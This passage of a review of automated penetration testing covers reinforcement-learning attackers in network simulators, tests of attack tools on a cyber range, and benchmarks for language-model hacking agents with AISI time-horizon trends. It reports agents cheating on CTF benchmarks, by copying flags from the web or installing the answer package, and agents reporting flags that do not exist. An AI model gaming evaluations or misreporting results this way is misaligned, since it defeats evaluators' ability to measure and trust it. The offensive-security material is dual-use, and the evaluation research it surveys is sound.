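On the single site, random choice solved more runs than the trained ε-greedy agent. The limit of 500 actions was generous for a network with 96 possible actions, so an agent could often find the right ones by chance. The rewards differed much more. The sensitive machines were worth 20 points together, so the random agent's best reward of −49 means its fastest run took 69 actions, while a trained agent's reward of 17 means it needed only three.

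In those runs the agent took only three actions, one to exploit each of the three necessary machines, and did no scanning. It had practised on the same network thousands of times, so it no longer needed to find out which services each machine ran. A tester on an unfamiliar network would have to scan for them first.

Schwartz next varied network size from 3 to 43 machines, with five services and ten random configurations at each size. All three trained agents did better than random choice up to 18 machines. Beyond that, the DQN and UCB agents got worse quickly, although they still solved more than half of the runs at 23 and 28 machines. The ε-greedy agent performed well up to 33 machines but was worse than random at 43.

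He also varied the number of services from 1 to 51 on networks of 18 machines. The ε-greedy agent stayed close to the best possible result throughout, and the UCB agent did somewhat worse but remained steady. The DQN did about as well as random choice at every setting, which is odd because in the other experiment it had beaten random choice on networks of the same size with five services.

Differences in training speed explain part of the pattern. On the three fixed layouts, the table-based agents completed at least 170,000 episodes in two minutes, while the DQN completed fewer than 5,000. Every additional service adds an action for each machine, which makes the neural network larger and slower. The experiments therefore measure how much each method could learn in two minutes on a laptop, and the methods might have ranked differently with more time.

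The underlying problem is that the number of actions grows with both machines and exploits, and extra computing time would not remove it. Chen and colleagues point out that a DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, and that many actions in a large set may have the same estimate. Their method rewards the agent for imitating recorded successful attacks. Schwartz suggested using one agent to choose the next machine and another to choose the exploit, much as the 2012 POMDP planner had separated planning across the network from planning against a single machine.

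### Three ways to score an episode

The share of runs solved measures how reliably an agent reaches the objective within the action limit. If the limit is generous, this share is a poor measure of skill, since even the random agent solved 97% of its runs.

Episode reward reflects how many actions an agent uses, but it combines several things in one number. Suppose a fast agent solves 29 of 30 NASim runs with a reward of 16 each. In the remaining run, it takes one sensitive machine and then gets stuck, using up all 500 actions for a reward of 10 − 500 = −490. Its mean reward is about −1. A slower agent that reliably solves every run in 21 actions also has a mean of −1.

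The table above gives the highest reward, which isn't affected by one bad run because it ignores failures altogether. The ε-greedy agent's best reward on the single site was 16, although it failed in three of its 30 runs.

Reward can also credit unfinished attacks, but only where the designer has assigned points. In Schwartz's experiments, an agent that compromised the first machine on the route and then got stuck scored −500, the same as one that compromised nothing.

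The number of steps to the goal measures how direct an attack was. A shorter attack takes less time and gives defenders less to notice. But this number exists only for runs that succeed, so an agent that fails on the harder networks can have a low average because the average excludes those networks.

### A harder test for the learners

In *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, Becker, Reti and colleagues (2024) complained that earlier papers had set too low a standard by comparing agents only with random choice, asking only whether the agent could solve a network, or training it on a single network without checking whether it could cope with another. Schwartz had also compared rewards with the theoretical maximum, but he used the same networks for training and evaluation in his three main tests.

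Becker and colleagues extended NASim and built three small scenarios in which the attacker starts inside the network:

- **Scenario A:** three of the four hosts run software with a known weakness, and the agent must match each one with the right exploit.
- **Scenario B:** one host sends a password over the network without encryption, and the agent must capture it and use it to log in.
- **Scenario C:** the agent must exploit one host, recover a weakly protected password from it, and use the password on a second host.

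Scenario C includes the same kind of password reuse as the office intrusion.

They also changed how exploits work. NASim let an agent repeat an exploit until it succeeded by chance, the problem Hoffmann had found in earlier models. After the change, an exploit always works on the version of a program it targets and never on any other.

In early trials, agents that trained on one network memorised the attack and skipped the scans. To prevent this, the researchers rearranged the hosts, which is like giving the machines different network addresses. Four hosts can be arranged in 24 ways, so the three scenarios gave 72 arrangements. In stage 1, an agent trained on all 24 arrangements of one scenario. In stage 2, a single agent trained on all 72. Stage 3 tested agents on arrangements left out of training.

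They compared Q-learning, DQN and A3C, an actor-critic method that trains several copies of the agent in parallel and combines what they learn. They tried 1,296 combinations of settings for Q-learning and the same number for A3C.

The DQN could solve one arrangement of Scenario A, but none of 384 versions could learn two. Becker and colleagues suspect that each change of arrangement undid what the neural network had learned from the previous one. Q-learning passed stage 1 only in Scenario A, while A3C passed it in all three scenarios. After 25 times as much training, one A3C agent solved all 72 arrangements in stage 2.

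A3C trained on the different arrangements at the same time, while Q-learning trained on them one after another, so the algorithms were not compared under identical conditions. Parallel training is part of A3C's design, but it may account for much of A3C's advantage here.

The researchers' baseline was Penbox, an automated testing tool that follows a decision tree written by people. It solved every arrangement too, so the useful comparison is the average number of actions:

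| Scenario | Fewest possible | Penbox | Q-learning | A3C trained on one scenario | A3C trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 17.5 | 12.4 (solved 24 of 24) | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| B | 6 | 21.5 | 11.0 (solved 14 of 24) | 6.5 | 11.6 |
| C | 6 | 23.5 | 10.5 (solved 16 of 24) | 13.5 | 21.5 |

According to the paper's abstract, A3C solved the scenarios with fewer actions than the baseline. This is clearly true in Scenario B. In Scenario A, the A3C agent trained on one scenario needed about as many actions as Penbox, and the agent trained on all three needed almost five more. Q-learning's low figures in Scenarios B and C cover only the arrangements it solved, so they cannot be compared with those of agents that solved all 24.

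The stage 3 results show limited generalisation. To solve all 24 arrangements, A3C had to train on 20 of them in Scenario A, 12 in Scenario B and 18 in Scenario C. Scenarios B and C each have two empty hosts, and swapping them changes nothing, so each scenario has only 12 distinct arrangements. Some of their "unseen" arrangements may therefore have been identical to ones in the training set.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list that matches exploits to vulnerable programs might make reinforcement learning unnecessary in Scenario A. They argue that agents must first be able to solve such easy tasks before they face more complicated ones. Their agents could handle only networks with the same number of hosts as in training, and adding a new attack technique required retraining.

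## How simulator results held up on real machines

The scores in the previous section came from simulators or from a few practice machines. *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators* (Holm and Helgeson, 2026) describes a larger test. Holm and Helgeson, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, ran four automated attack tools for about 1,700 hours on a cyber range. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, Caldera 7%, and Infection Monkey none. Deep Exploit, which Takaesu had claimed could pick the right exploit in as little as one attempt, did not discover or compromise any machines.

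### Four attack tools on one cyber range

Holm and Helgeson searched GitHub for tools that could find and attack machines on a network without a human operator. They filtered 23,257 projects down to five, added Lore, which their own agency had developed, and then dropped two tools that would not run properly. One of these, AutoPentest-DRL, uses reinforcement learning, but its developers offer its attacks on real networks only as a demonstration. None of the remaining four had learned to attack in a simulator, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about simulators. It tests the broader assumption that a tool which looks capable on paper or on practice machines will cope with a realistic network.

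The range had 56 machines in eight segments and resembled a network from a 2024 defence exercise. To reach the industrial control systems, an attacker had to go through the headquarters workstations and then a segment of operator machines. The range had no antivirus software, and its monitoring system recorded alerts without blocking anything.

Each test lasted six hours and began with a foothold on one workstation, because Caldera and Infection Monkey cannot start without one. The researchers used four starting positions:

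- a Windows user with administrator rights on every Windows workstation in the domain;
- an ordinary Windows user;
- a Linux administrator;
- an ordinary Linux user.

The tools received a standard word list for cracking passwords but no information about the targets, except that Deep Exploit needed their addresses to run.

Holm and Helgeson scored the tools using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 goals, called tactics. Their 15 measures covered 12 of the tactics. For example, the number of machines a tool found counted towards discovery, and the number it compromised counted towards privilege escalation and lateral movement. The tests had no single final objective, so a tool could score on some tactics and fail on others. The table gives averages over all the tests.

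| Measure | Maximum | Lore | Caldera | Infection Monkey | Deep Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines found | 56 | 56 | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Machines compromised | 55 | 53 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts with a password or password hash obtained | 134 | 106 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High-severity alerts | – | 9,983 | 8,604 | 8,736 | 9,718 |

Caldera compromised other machines only when it started as the Windows administrator, which its average doesn't show. If the tests were split evenly among the four starting positions, it compromised about 15 machines from that one. Lore compromised nearly every machine from all four positions, usually within about three hours.

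Deep Exploit's failure is the most informative about automated exploit choice. The range contained Linux machines with flaws that Metasploit could exploit, and the researchers had already run the tool's training mode on the same network. It still made about 2,000 exploit attempts without choosing an exploit that worked. Holm and Helgeson say its developers built it for machines like Metasploitable 2, where one exploit is often enough.

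The researchers attribute most of the gap to Lore's ability to chain actions together. Lore exploited some Linux workstations, collected and cracked password hashes, tried the passwords on other machines, and reached the closed segments through the machines it had taken over. Caldera could not use stolen passwords with the remote-access methods it needed, and Infection Monkey had only 13 modules. Lore and Deep Exploit both use machine learning to rank possible actions, but the researchers think the hand-written rules mattered far more, because those rules made the necessary actions available.

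Comparing the tools' features would have been a poor way to predict the results. Caldera at least partly supports 54% of ATT&CK techniques, and Lore supports 49%. But Caldera's figure counts all 2,157 of its modules, while the tests used the 162 in a profile that its documentation recommends.

Lore also had the advantage that the range resembled networks it had been exposed to before. Holm and Helgeson acknowledge the resemblance, although they did not train Lore's models on the range itself. Lore's 97% result may not carry over to a different kind of network. Unfamiliarity with the range is a less likely explanation for the other tools' failures, although Caldera's users normally write extra actions for their own networks.

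### What the simulators leave out

*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning-Based Penetration Testing Methodologies* (Chen, 2025) reviewed about 30 papers and concluded that attackers trained in simulators are hard to apply directly to real networks. Several simplifications in the simulators contribute to this difficulty.

NASim uses a random draw to determine whether an exploit works, so an agent can repeat the exploit until it succeeds. Hoffmann had found the same flaw in earlier models. Koo, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *E-NASim*, argue that the draw also hides the conditions an attack depends on, so agents may learn attacks that could never work. E-NASim replaces the draw with explicit rules for what each action requires and what it changes. But chance does play some part on real machines. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023), in *NASimEmu*, saw exploits fail for no obvious reason and then work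 when the agent repeated them.

Simulators also have a short, fixed list of actions. Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, point out that a human attack team may have more than ten ways to explore a network, each suited to different configurations. Many simulators offer only a single "network discovery" action, so an agent trained on it doesn't learn which method to use.

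Simulated scans are free of noise, whereas on a real network connections drop and two versions of a program can look the same from outside. NASim also sometimes reveals more than a scan could. Nguyen (2024), in *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a successful exploit in NASim reveals all of a host's services and its operating system, even if the agent never scanned the host.

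Real tools also print text that someone has to interpret, while a simulated agent receives a list of numbers. In the Swedish tests, Infection Monkey ran a password-extraction tool as a Windows administrator and got neither passwords nor an error message, which a person might have investigated. An agent connected to real tools doesn't necessarily face this problem. Janisch and colleagues, for example, wrote a program that ran the tools and converted their output back into the simulator's format.

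These weaknesses are harder to notice when an agent is trained and tested on the same network, because it can memorise a route and skip the scans, as Schwartz's agent did. Janisch and colleagues, like Becker and colleagues, think agents should face unfamiliar networks. NASim ends the episode for the agent, but Janisch and colleagues add that real testers do not know how many machines hold sensitive data, so an agent also has to decide when to stop.

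### A new network in every episode

*Learning Robust Penetration-Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) addresses memorisation by introducing StochNASim, a version of NASim that generates a new network for every episode. Each network has five to eight hosts, and each host gets a new operating system, services and processes. The agent must gain administrator rights on two sensitive hosts. Each observation contains only the result of the latest action, so the agent has to remember what it found earlier.

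The researchers compared five agents, all trained with PPO:

- plain PPO, which had no memory;
- frame stacking, which showed the agent its most recent observations together;
- augmented observations, which added a running record of everything the agent had discovered, like a tester's notes;
- an LSTM, a neural network that carries a compressed summary of the past from one step to the next;
- a transformer, a neural network that can refer back to any earlier observation.

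The agent with the running record earned the most reward, and it learned twice as fast as the transformer and four times as fast as the others. On newly generated networks, the agents with the running record, the transformer and frame stacking all finished in about 15 to 20 steps.

The two agents took similar numbers of steps but behaved very differently. The agent with the running record scanned hosts and chose matching exploits, while the transformer skipped scanning and tried every exploit in turn. StochNASim's settings keep the penalty for guessing low. With two operating systems and two services, there are only four exploits per host, at 3 points each, so trying all of them once carries a penalty of 12 points, compared with 5 for two scans and the right exploit. Trying every exploit would be hopeless if there were thousands, as Deep Exploit's failed attempts suggest.

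The randomly generated networks also contained patterns that the agents could learn. Four of the five agents did best on networks with seven hosts, which Simon and colleagues attribute to the generator putting the seventh host in a predictable place. When an eighth host created another subnetwork, performance fell for every agent except plain PPO.

To measure overfitting, the researchers trained one version of the agent with the running record on four fixed networks, one of each size, and another on a new network every episode. The first version learned its networks in about 250,000 steps but did much worse on unfamiliar ones. The second needed the full million steps but kept its performance on new networks, which is good evidence that varied training reduces memorisation. However, the new networks came from the same generator, with the same few services and the same 90% exploit success rate,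 so the experiment does not measure how the agent would do on real machines.

### Moving trained agents onto virtual machines

An emulator runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines. Several groups have paired an emulator with a simulator, so that an agent can train quickly in the simulator and then run against the real software.

NASimEmu's simulator and emulator share the same interface. Janisch and colleagues first used the simulator to compare two neural networks. The first, a conventional network, had separate weights for each position in a list of up to 30 hosts. The second applied the same calculation to every host, so it could handle a network of any size, unlike Becker and colleagues' agents. The two did about equally well on the layouts used in training, but the second did better on layouts with different connections and sizes. The published scores can be compared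 between the two designs but not between familiar and new layouts, so they don't measure how much performance dropped on new layouts.

Janisch and colleagues then moved one trained agent to an emulated network of ten virtual machines, including the router and the attacker's machine. The agent broke into the first host, used it to reach hidden parts of the network, and recovered a sensitive file within 17 tracked steps. When an action failed, the agent usually repeated it, because nothing in its observation had changed. This worked because the failures were temporary, but on a patched host the agent could keep retrying indefinitely.

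The researchers conclude that their simulator is realistic, but a single successful run shows only that transfer is possible, not how often it works. The emulated network also used a layout from the agent's training, and every sensitive host ran a database service, which gave the agent a clue about where to look. Like the original NASim, NASimEmu did not model stolen passwords, so it could not test password reuse.

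Nguyen tested transfer more systematically with PenGym, which runs NASim's scenarios on virtual machines. The hardest experiment used 16 hosts, and agents failed if they did not reach both targets within 2,000 steps. The table shows average results for agents trained with Q-learning.

| Training environment | Success in the simulator | Steps in the simulator | Success on virtual machines | Steps on virtual machines |
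|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NASim | 10 of 10 | 23.2 | 0.2 of 10 | 1,982.6 |
| NASim with corrected rules | 10 of 10 | 27.5 | 10 of 10 | 25.9 |
| PenGym | 10 of 10 | 24.1 | 10 of 10 | 24.5 |

The first row shows that agents can score perfectly in the simulator and still fail on virtual machines. Nguyen traced the failures to errors in NASim's rules, which let exploits from the internet pass through a firewall that should have blocked them, let scans reveal blocked services, and let a host launch a remote exploit against itself. Agents had learned routes that existed only because of these errors. Once Nguyen corrected the rules, agents trained in the simulator succeeded every time on the virtual machines.

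That recovery is encouraging, but the agents were tested on the same network they had trained on. Nguyen had also adjusted the two environments to match. The simulated exploits worked almost every time, and PenGym collected extra information after each successful exploit because NASim provides it. The experiment shows that an accurate simulator can prepare an agent for a known network, but it did not test the agent on an unfamiliar one.

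Li and colleagues avoided writing most of the rules by hand. Their system, CyGIL, records what happens when an agent acts on an emulated network, then builds a simulator from the records. The simulator estimates the probability of each result by counting:

P(result | situation, action) = times the action led to that result in that situation / times the agent took that action in that situation

If an action produced one result eight times and another twice, the simulator uses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent tries an action not in the records, the simulator usually assumes nothing changes.

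The example attack started from one compromised machine and aimed for the server that controlled the Windows network. Training on the emulator alone took 7 to 20 days, while training in a finished simulator took 6 to 26 minutes on average. But collecting enough data for that simulator took about as long as training on the emulator, and ten days of random actions did not provide enough. Li and colleagues therefore alternated between the emulator and the simulator. After about 37 hours, nearly all of them on the emulator, they had an agent that followed the best attack in all 50 emulator tests. As with PenGym, the agent was tested on the network it had trained on, and a different network would require new data.

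### Where simulators are still useful

Researchers keep using simulators despite their errors because, as CyGIL shows, they can try another learning method or reward in minutes once the data exist. Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues (2026) designed NASimJax to run thousands of simulated networks in parallel, so that agents can practise on a wide range of them.

PenGym's training time depends on its optimisations, so it weakens the argument from speed less than it appears to. Q-learning on its largest network took about two hours, compared with 72 minutes in the corrected simulator. But a test run on the virtual machines took about seven minutes, and 4,000 training episodes at that rate would take 19 days. A system that ran every action afresh would therefore be much slower than PenGym.

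Simulators also make fair comparisons easier. Simon and colleagues could give every agent the same sequence of generated networks. In their overfitting test, they could change whether networks repeated while keeping the range of network sizes and the exploit success rate the same. Holm and Helgeson, by contrast, had to restore every machine and check the cyber range before each test. Simulated attacks also cannot damage anything. Holm and Helgeson doubted that many administrators would let automated attacks run on their networks while the administrators were out of the office.

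Defenders also need to practise against many attacks. *NetSecGame*, a simulator from the security research group Stratosphere IPS, lets defending agents learn to monitor traffic and block attackers over millions of training steps, whereas NASimEmu has no active defender. Defenders can also learn the simulator's mistakes, since an agent trained on simulated alerts may not recognise real ones. For this reason, PenGym's researchers suggest training defenders in realistic environments, according to AlphaGalileo's *Towards a Safe Society 5.0*.

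Holm and Helgeson found it "a daunting task" to collect enough attempts for reinforcement learning, even with their own cyber range, but they also call the validity of current simulators "uncertain at best". They were adding language models to Lore for problems that have no general solution, such as finding a weakness in an organisation's own script.

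## 2023 to 2026: language-model agents scored on separate tasks

Planners and reinforcement-learning attackers choose from a prewritten list of actions, while a language-model agent writes its own commands as text. A real machine runs the commands, and the agent reads the output. It can use any program on its machine, or write a short script if no program fits. In the office intrusion, it could find the accountant's password by reading the file that contains it.

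Because a language-model agent has no fixed list of actions to search, its failure shows only that one attempt failed, whereas Metric-FF had ruled out every sequence of the modelled actions when it found no plan. The agent may also write commands that do not work, or misread the output of those that do.

The earliest systems were only partly automated. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes PentestGPT, which could reason about an attack but needed a person to run each command and report the result. Later systems connected the model directly to tools so that it could run commands itself. The survey covers two papers from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

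### The agent loop and the scaffold

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, describe a loop with three parts, which their agent repeats in every round t:

1. **Act:** (r_t, a_t) = Act(m_t). The model reads its memory m_t and writes a response r_t, which contains an action a_t.
2. **Execute:** (s_t, o_t) = Execute(s_{t−1}, a_t). The action changes the state of the machines from s_{t−1} to s_t and produces an observation o_t.
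3. **Update:** m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t). The response and the observation go into the memory for the next round.

In the office network, the memory would start with the objective and the web server's address. The model might respond with a plan, a reason for starting with the server's software, and a command that lists what the server runs. The surrounding program would pick out the command, run it on a Linux machine and add the output to the memory. The model would then read that output and write its next response. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches the limit on rounds.

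The scaffold is everything in this loop except the model. It supplies the instructions and tools, runs the commands, and controls how much of the history the model receives. Zhang and colleagues' scaffold kept the initial instructions and the last three rounds. A password that appeared in round 5 would therefore be gone by round 9, unless the model had copied it into its later responses. A long intrusion would probably expose this weakness, even though a short puzzle may never do so.

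Zhang and colleagues also tried adding web search and a more flexible terminal. These changes improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance but worsened GPT-4o's, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold.

More elaborate scaffolds do not reliably score higher. Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks on the same tasks with the same underlying model. Three of the six best on easy and medium tasks used a single agent, although many of the other frameworks divided the work among several. Two general-purpose coding agents with minimal instructions scored 72 and 69, higher than most of the specialised frameworks. Removing one framework's library of security knowledge raised its score from 42 to 57, because the library often returned material that did not fit the target and misdirected the agent.

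### A flag or a working exploit as proof

Evaluators first tested these agents on existing CTF puzzles and on software with publicly known vulnerabilities. Both kinds of material were plentiful, and a program could check the result. These are some of the main collections:

| Collection | Year | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 2023 | High-school CTF puzzles |
| NYU CTF Bench | 2024 | About 200 university-level CTF puzzles |
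| Cybench | 2024 | 40 professional-level CTF puzzles |
| Fang and colleagues' set | 2024 | 15 known vulnerabilities |
| CVE-Bench | 2025 | 40 known vulnerabilities in web applications |
| CyberGym | 2025 | 1,507 known vulnerabilities in open-source software |
| ExploitGym | 2026 | 898 tasks on ordinary programs, a browser component and operating-system kernels |

Zhang and colleagues scored each Cybench attempt pass or fail. They measured a puzzle's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it in the original competition had taken, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guiding questions, the eight models they tested in 2024 solved no puzzle that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes, but most attempts at the quicker puzzles succeeded.

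Other early results looked better. In a 2024 experiment listed by He and colleagues, GPT-4 placed in the top 11.5% of a live university competition. A ranking depends on who else entered, so this result does not contradict the low limit on what agents could solve in Cybench.

In tests on known vulnerabilities, the agent must exploit a flaw previously found in real software. This was also hard at first. The best agent in CyberGym's original 2025 evaluation succeeded on 17.9% of tasks at one of the benchmark's four difficulty levels. Peng and colleagues found that, in a challenge built around a known vulnerability, about 57% of attempts identified the right entry in the public catalogue but failed to produce a working attack.

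### Flags without the intended attack

An agent can obtain a flag without breaking in. Organisers and players publish solutions to old CTF puzzles, so a model may have seen the answer in training or may find it online during the test.

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) gave an existing agent web search, which human players also use, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. In 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it followed a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers.

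Lee and colleagues also told agents without the added search tool not to use prior knowledge of the puzzles. Across two models, the number of solved puzzles fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the drop to remembered solutions. But the instruction was to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge", which may also have discouraged the agents from using legitimate security knowledge.

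Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. Their success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Harder live puzzles may explain some of the difference. All the models in the study were well behind the best of 2026, so the figures are better evidence about the benchmark than about current agents. Lee and colleagues also found faults, such as missing files, in 26 of the benchmark's puzzles.

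*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined records of agents' actions to separate genuine exploitation from shortcuts. Across six models, the median rate of recovering the flag was 79% of runs on InterCode-CTF and 36% on Cybench. Only 64% of the InterCode-CTF recoveries and 62% of the Cybench recoveries were genuine. On a set of Hack The Box puzzles, the genuine share was 81%. The 36% median shows that Cybench still separates models, but it gives little indication of how close the strongest models are to solving the whole benchmark.

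Cheating also occurs outside public puzzles. In July 2026, AISI reported finding it in all of its own cyber capability evaluations.

Agents also make the opposite mistake and report flags that do not exist. Eight of Peng and colleagues' 13 frameworks did so at least once, for instance by mistaking an encoded string for a flag. Switching to stronger models did not stop this. A CTF grader rejects a false flag and the attempt scores zero, but a real penetration test has no known answer to check against, so an agent could stop early and report a break-in that never happened.

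### What pass@k rewards

Language models can produce different commands each time they face the same task, so evaluators often give them several attempts and report pass@k, the chance of at least one success. If the k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a pass@5 (the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds) of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. The chance that all five succeed is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%.

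Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry easily, can tell when an attempt has worked, and loses nothing by failing. Someone attacking a copy of a program on their own computer meets these conditions. An intruder on a monitored network usually doesn't, because the first failed attempt may alert the defenders or crash the target. Pass@k is also a poor fit for a company that buys one automated test, because the company needs to know how often a single run finds the weakness.

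An average success rate across tasks is not enough to calculate pass@k. Suppose one agent has a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 30% per attempt, but with five attempts per task, the first would solve about 83% of the tasks and the second would still solve 30%.

Several short attempts also cannot replace one long attempt. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model completed its 32-step corporate range with a budget below 30 million tokens. On that evidence, twelve attempts of 2.5 million tokens each would all fail, even though they would use 30 million tokens in total.

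The AI security company Irregular has proposed another measure, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed and so, unlike pass@k, includes the cost of failures. If an attempt costs $10 and works 30% of the time, each success costs about $33. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that this cost should fall at first as the budget per attempt grows, because more attempts have time to finish, and then rise, because the extra tokens go to attempts that are already stuck.

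### Reinforcement learning returns

Researchers returned to reinforcement learning in this period, using it to train the language model itself. *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model with 8 billion parameters in two stages.

The first stage of training used about 14,000 examples drawn from more than 500 published walkthroughs of practice machines. Each example contained a thought, a command and the resulting output. The walkthroughs did not record what the experts were thinking, so another language model wrote plausible thoughts, which people then checked. The model being trained had to predict the next thought and command, and most of the reward was for matching the expert's command. This reward favours the expert's route even where another would have worked.

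In the second stage, the model attempted InterCode-CTF puzzles and learned from the results. It earned 1 point for finding the flag and 0.1 for each valid command that ran successfully, and it lost 0.1 for each command that failed. An attempt had at most eight rounds, so eight successful commands could earn 0.8 points even if none brought the model closer to the flag.

Both stages used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, unlike A2C and PPO, has no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If four attempts score 1.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the choices in the first attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely.

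Kong and colleagues tested the trained model on Cybench and on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks that can also be scored by milestones reached. The table gives pass@3 scores.

| Model | AutoPenBench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| First stage only | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Second stage only | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Pentest-R1, both stages | 24.2% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 12.5% |
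| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written reasoning | 27.3% | 10.0% |

Training raised Pentest-R1's score on AutoPenBench substantially, from one solved task to eight. The comparisons with other models are much less certain, because it solved only one task more than GPT-4o and one fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Cybench, Pentest-R1 solved six of 40 puzzles, compared with three for the untrained model. These scores were competitive for a small model in 2025, before the large gains of the following year.

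The training also made InterCode-CTF less useful as a test, because puzzles that an agent has practised on no longer test it fairly. He and colleagues find that CTF platforms are now regularly used for both training and testing. They warn that a pass-or-fail score cannot show whether an agent has real skill or has adapted to the benchmark.

### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI has a collection of separate tasks that it calls its narrow cyber suite. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the suite has 96 tasks, and AISI uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. Eighteen of those 70 are for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 are at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and 8 at expert level. An expert task typically requires at least ten years' experience.

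Models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI measured a 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview on expert tasks.

To put all the levels on one scale, AISI estimates a time horizon, as described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The calculation has four steps:

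1. Give each task a length, which is the time a human expert needs. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
2. Run the model on every task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.
3. Fit a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. Find the length at which the curve crosses 80%. This is the horizon.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself takes.

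The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen as the threshold. A simple curve of this kind is P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b), where P(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, T is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, is then T / 4^(1/b). With b = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

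In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. In November 2025, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or just under threefold growth per year. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### When the long tasks ran out

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but the suite had too few long tasks to measure by how much. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

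Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model sometimes fails. If it solves the longest tasks every time, the data contain no point where its success rate starts to fall, and the fitted curve could start to drop almost anywhere beyond the longest task. AISI could therefore put a rough lower bound on these horizons but not a useful upper one. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons at all.

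The limit keeps the suite usable, but it also lowers the scores. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 to 50 million tokens. The tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a human needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In July 2026, AISI estimated the best models' time horizon at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The larger budget also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, shortening the doubling time by about 38%. Unless AISI added longer tasks between May and July, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task in the suite.

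As of late November 2026, AISI's list of blog posts included no newer time-horizon estimate. Two other projects used a 50% threshold and different tasks. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) refers to his estimate from June 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a later study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and ten security professionals.

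| Estimate | Success threshold | Tokens per task | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | – | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, models of early 2026 | 50% | 2 million | About 3 hours | 5.7 months |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 10 million | 10.5 hours | – |
| AISI, July 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million | About 2 hours | – |
| AISI, July 2026 | 80% | 50 million | 14 hours | – |

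The doubling times are much closer than the horizons. Going from 6 minutes to 3 hours takes almost five doublings, or about two years at Peters's rate, but less than a year separates his estimate from the models Lyptus tested. Differences in tasks and methods must account for much of the difference. Peters allowed one attempt per task, relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times, and took all his longer tasks from CTF competitions.

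*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) found that by mid-2026 agents also reliably solved many kinds of puzzle in live competitions, but still struggled with new mathematical cryptography, unusual program logic and flaws that depend on exact timing. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that anyone who can install a coding agent can now solve some puzzles with public models, including some that technically skilled people using chatbots could not solve in 2025.

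### Single tasks and longer chains

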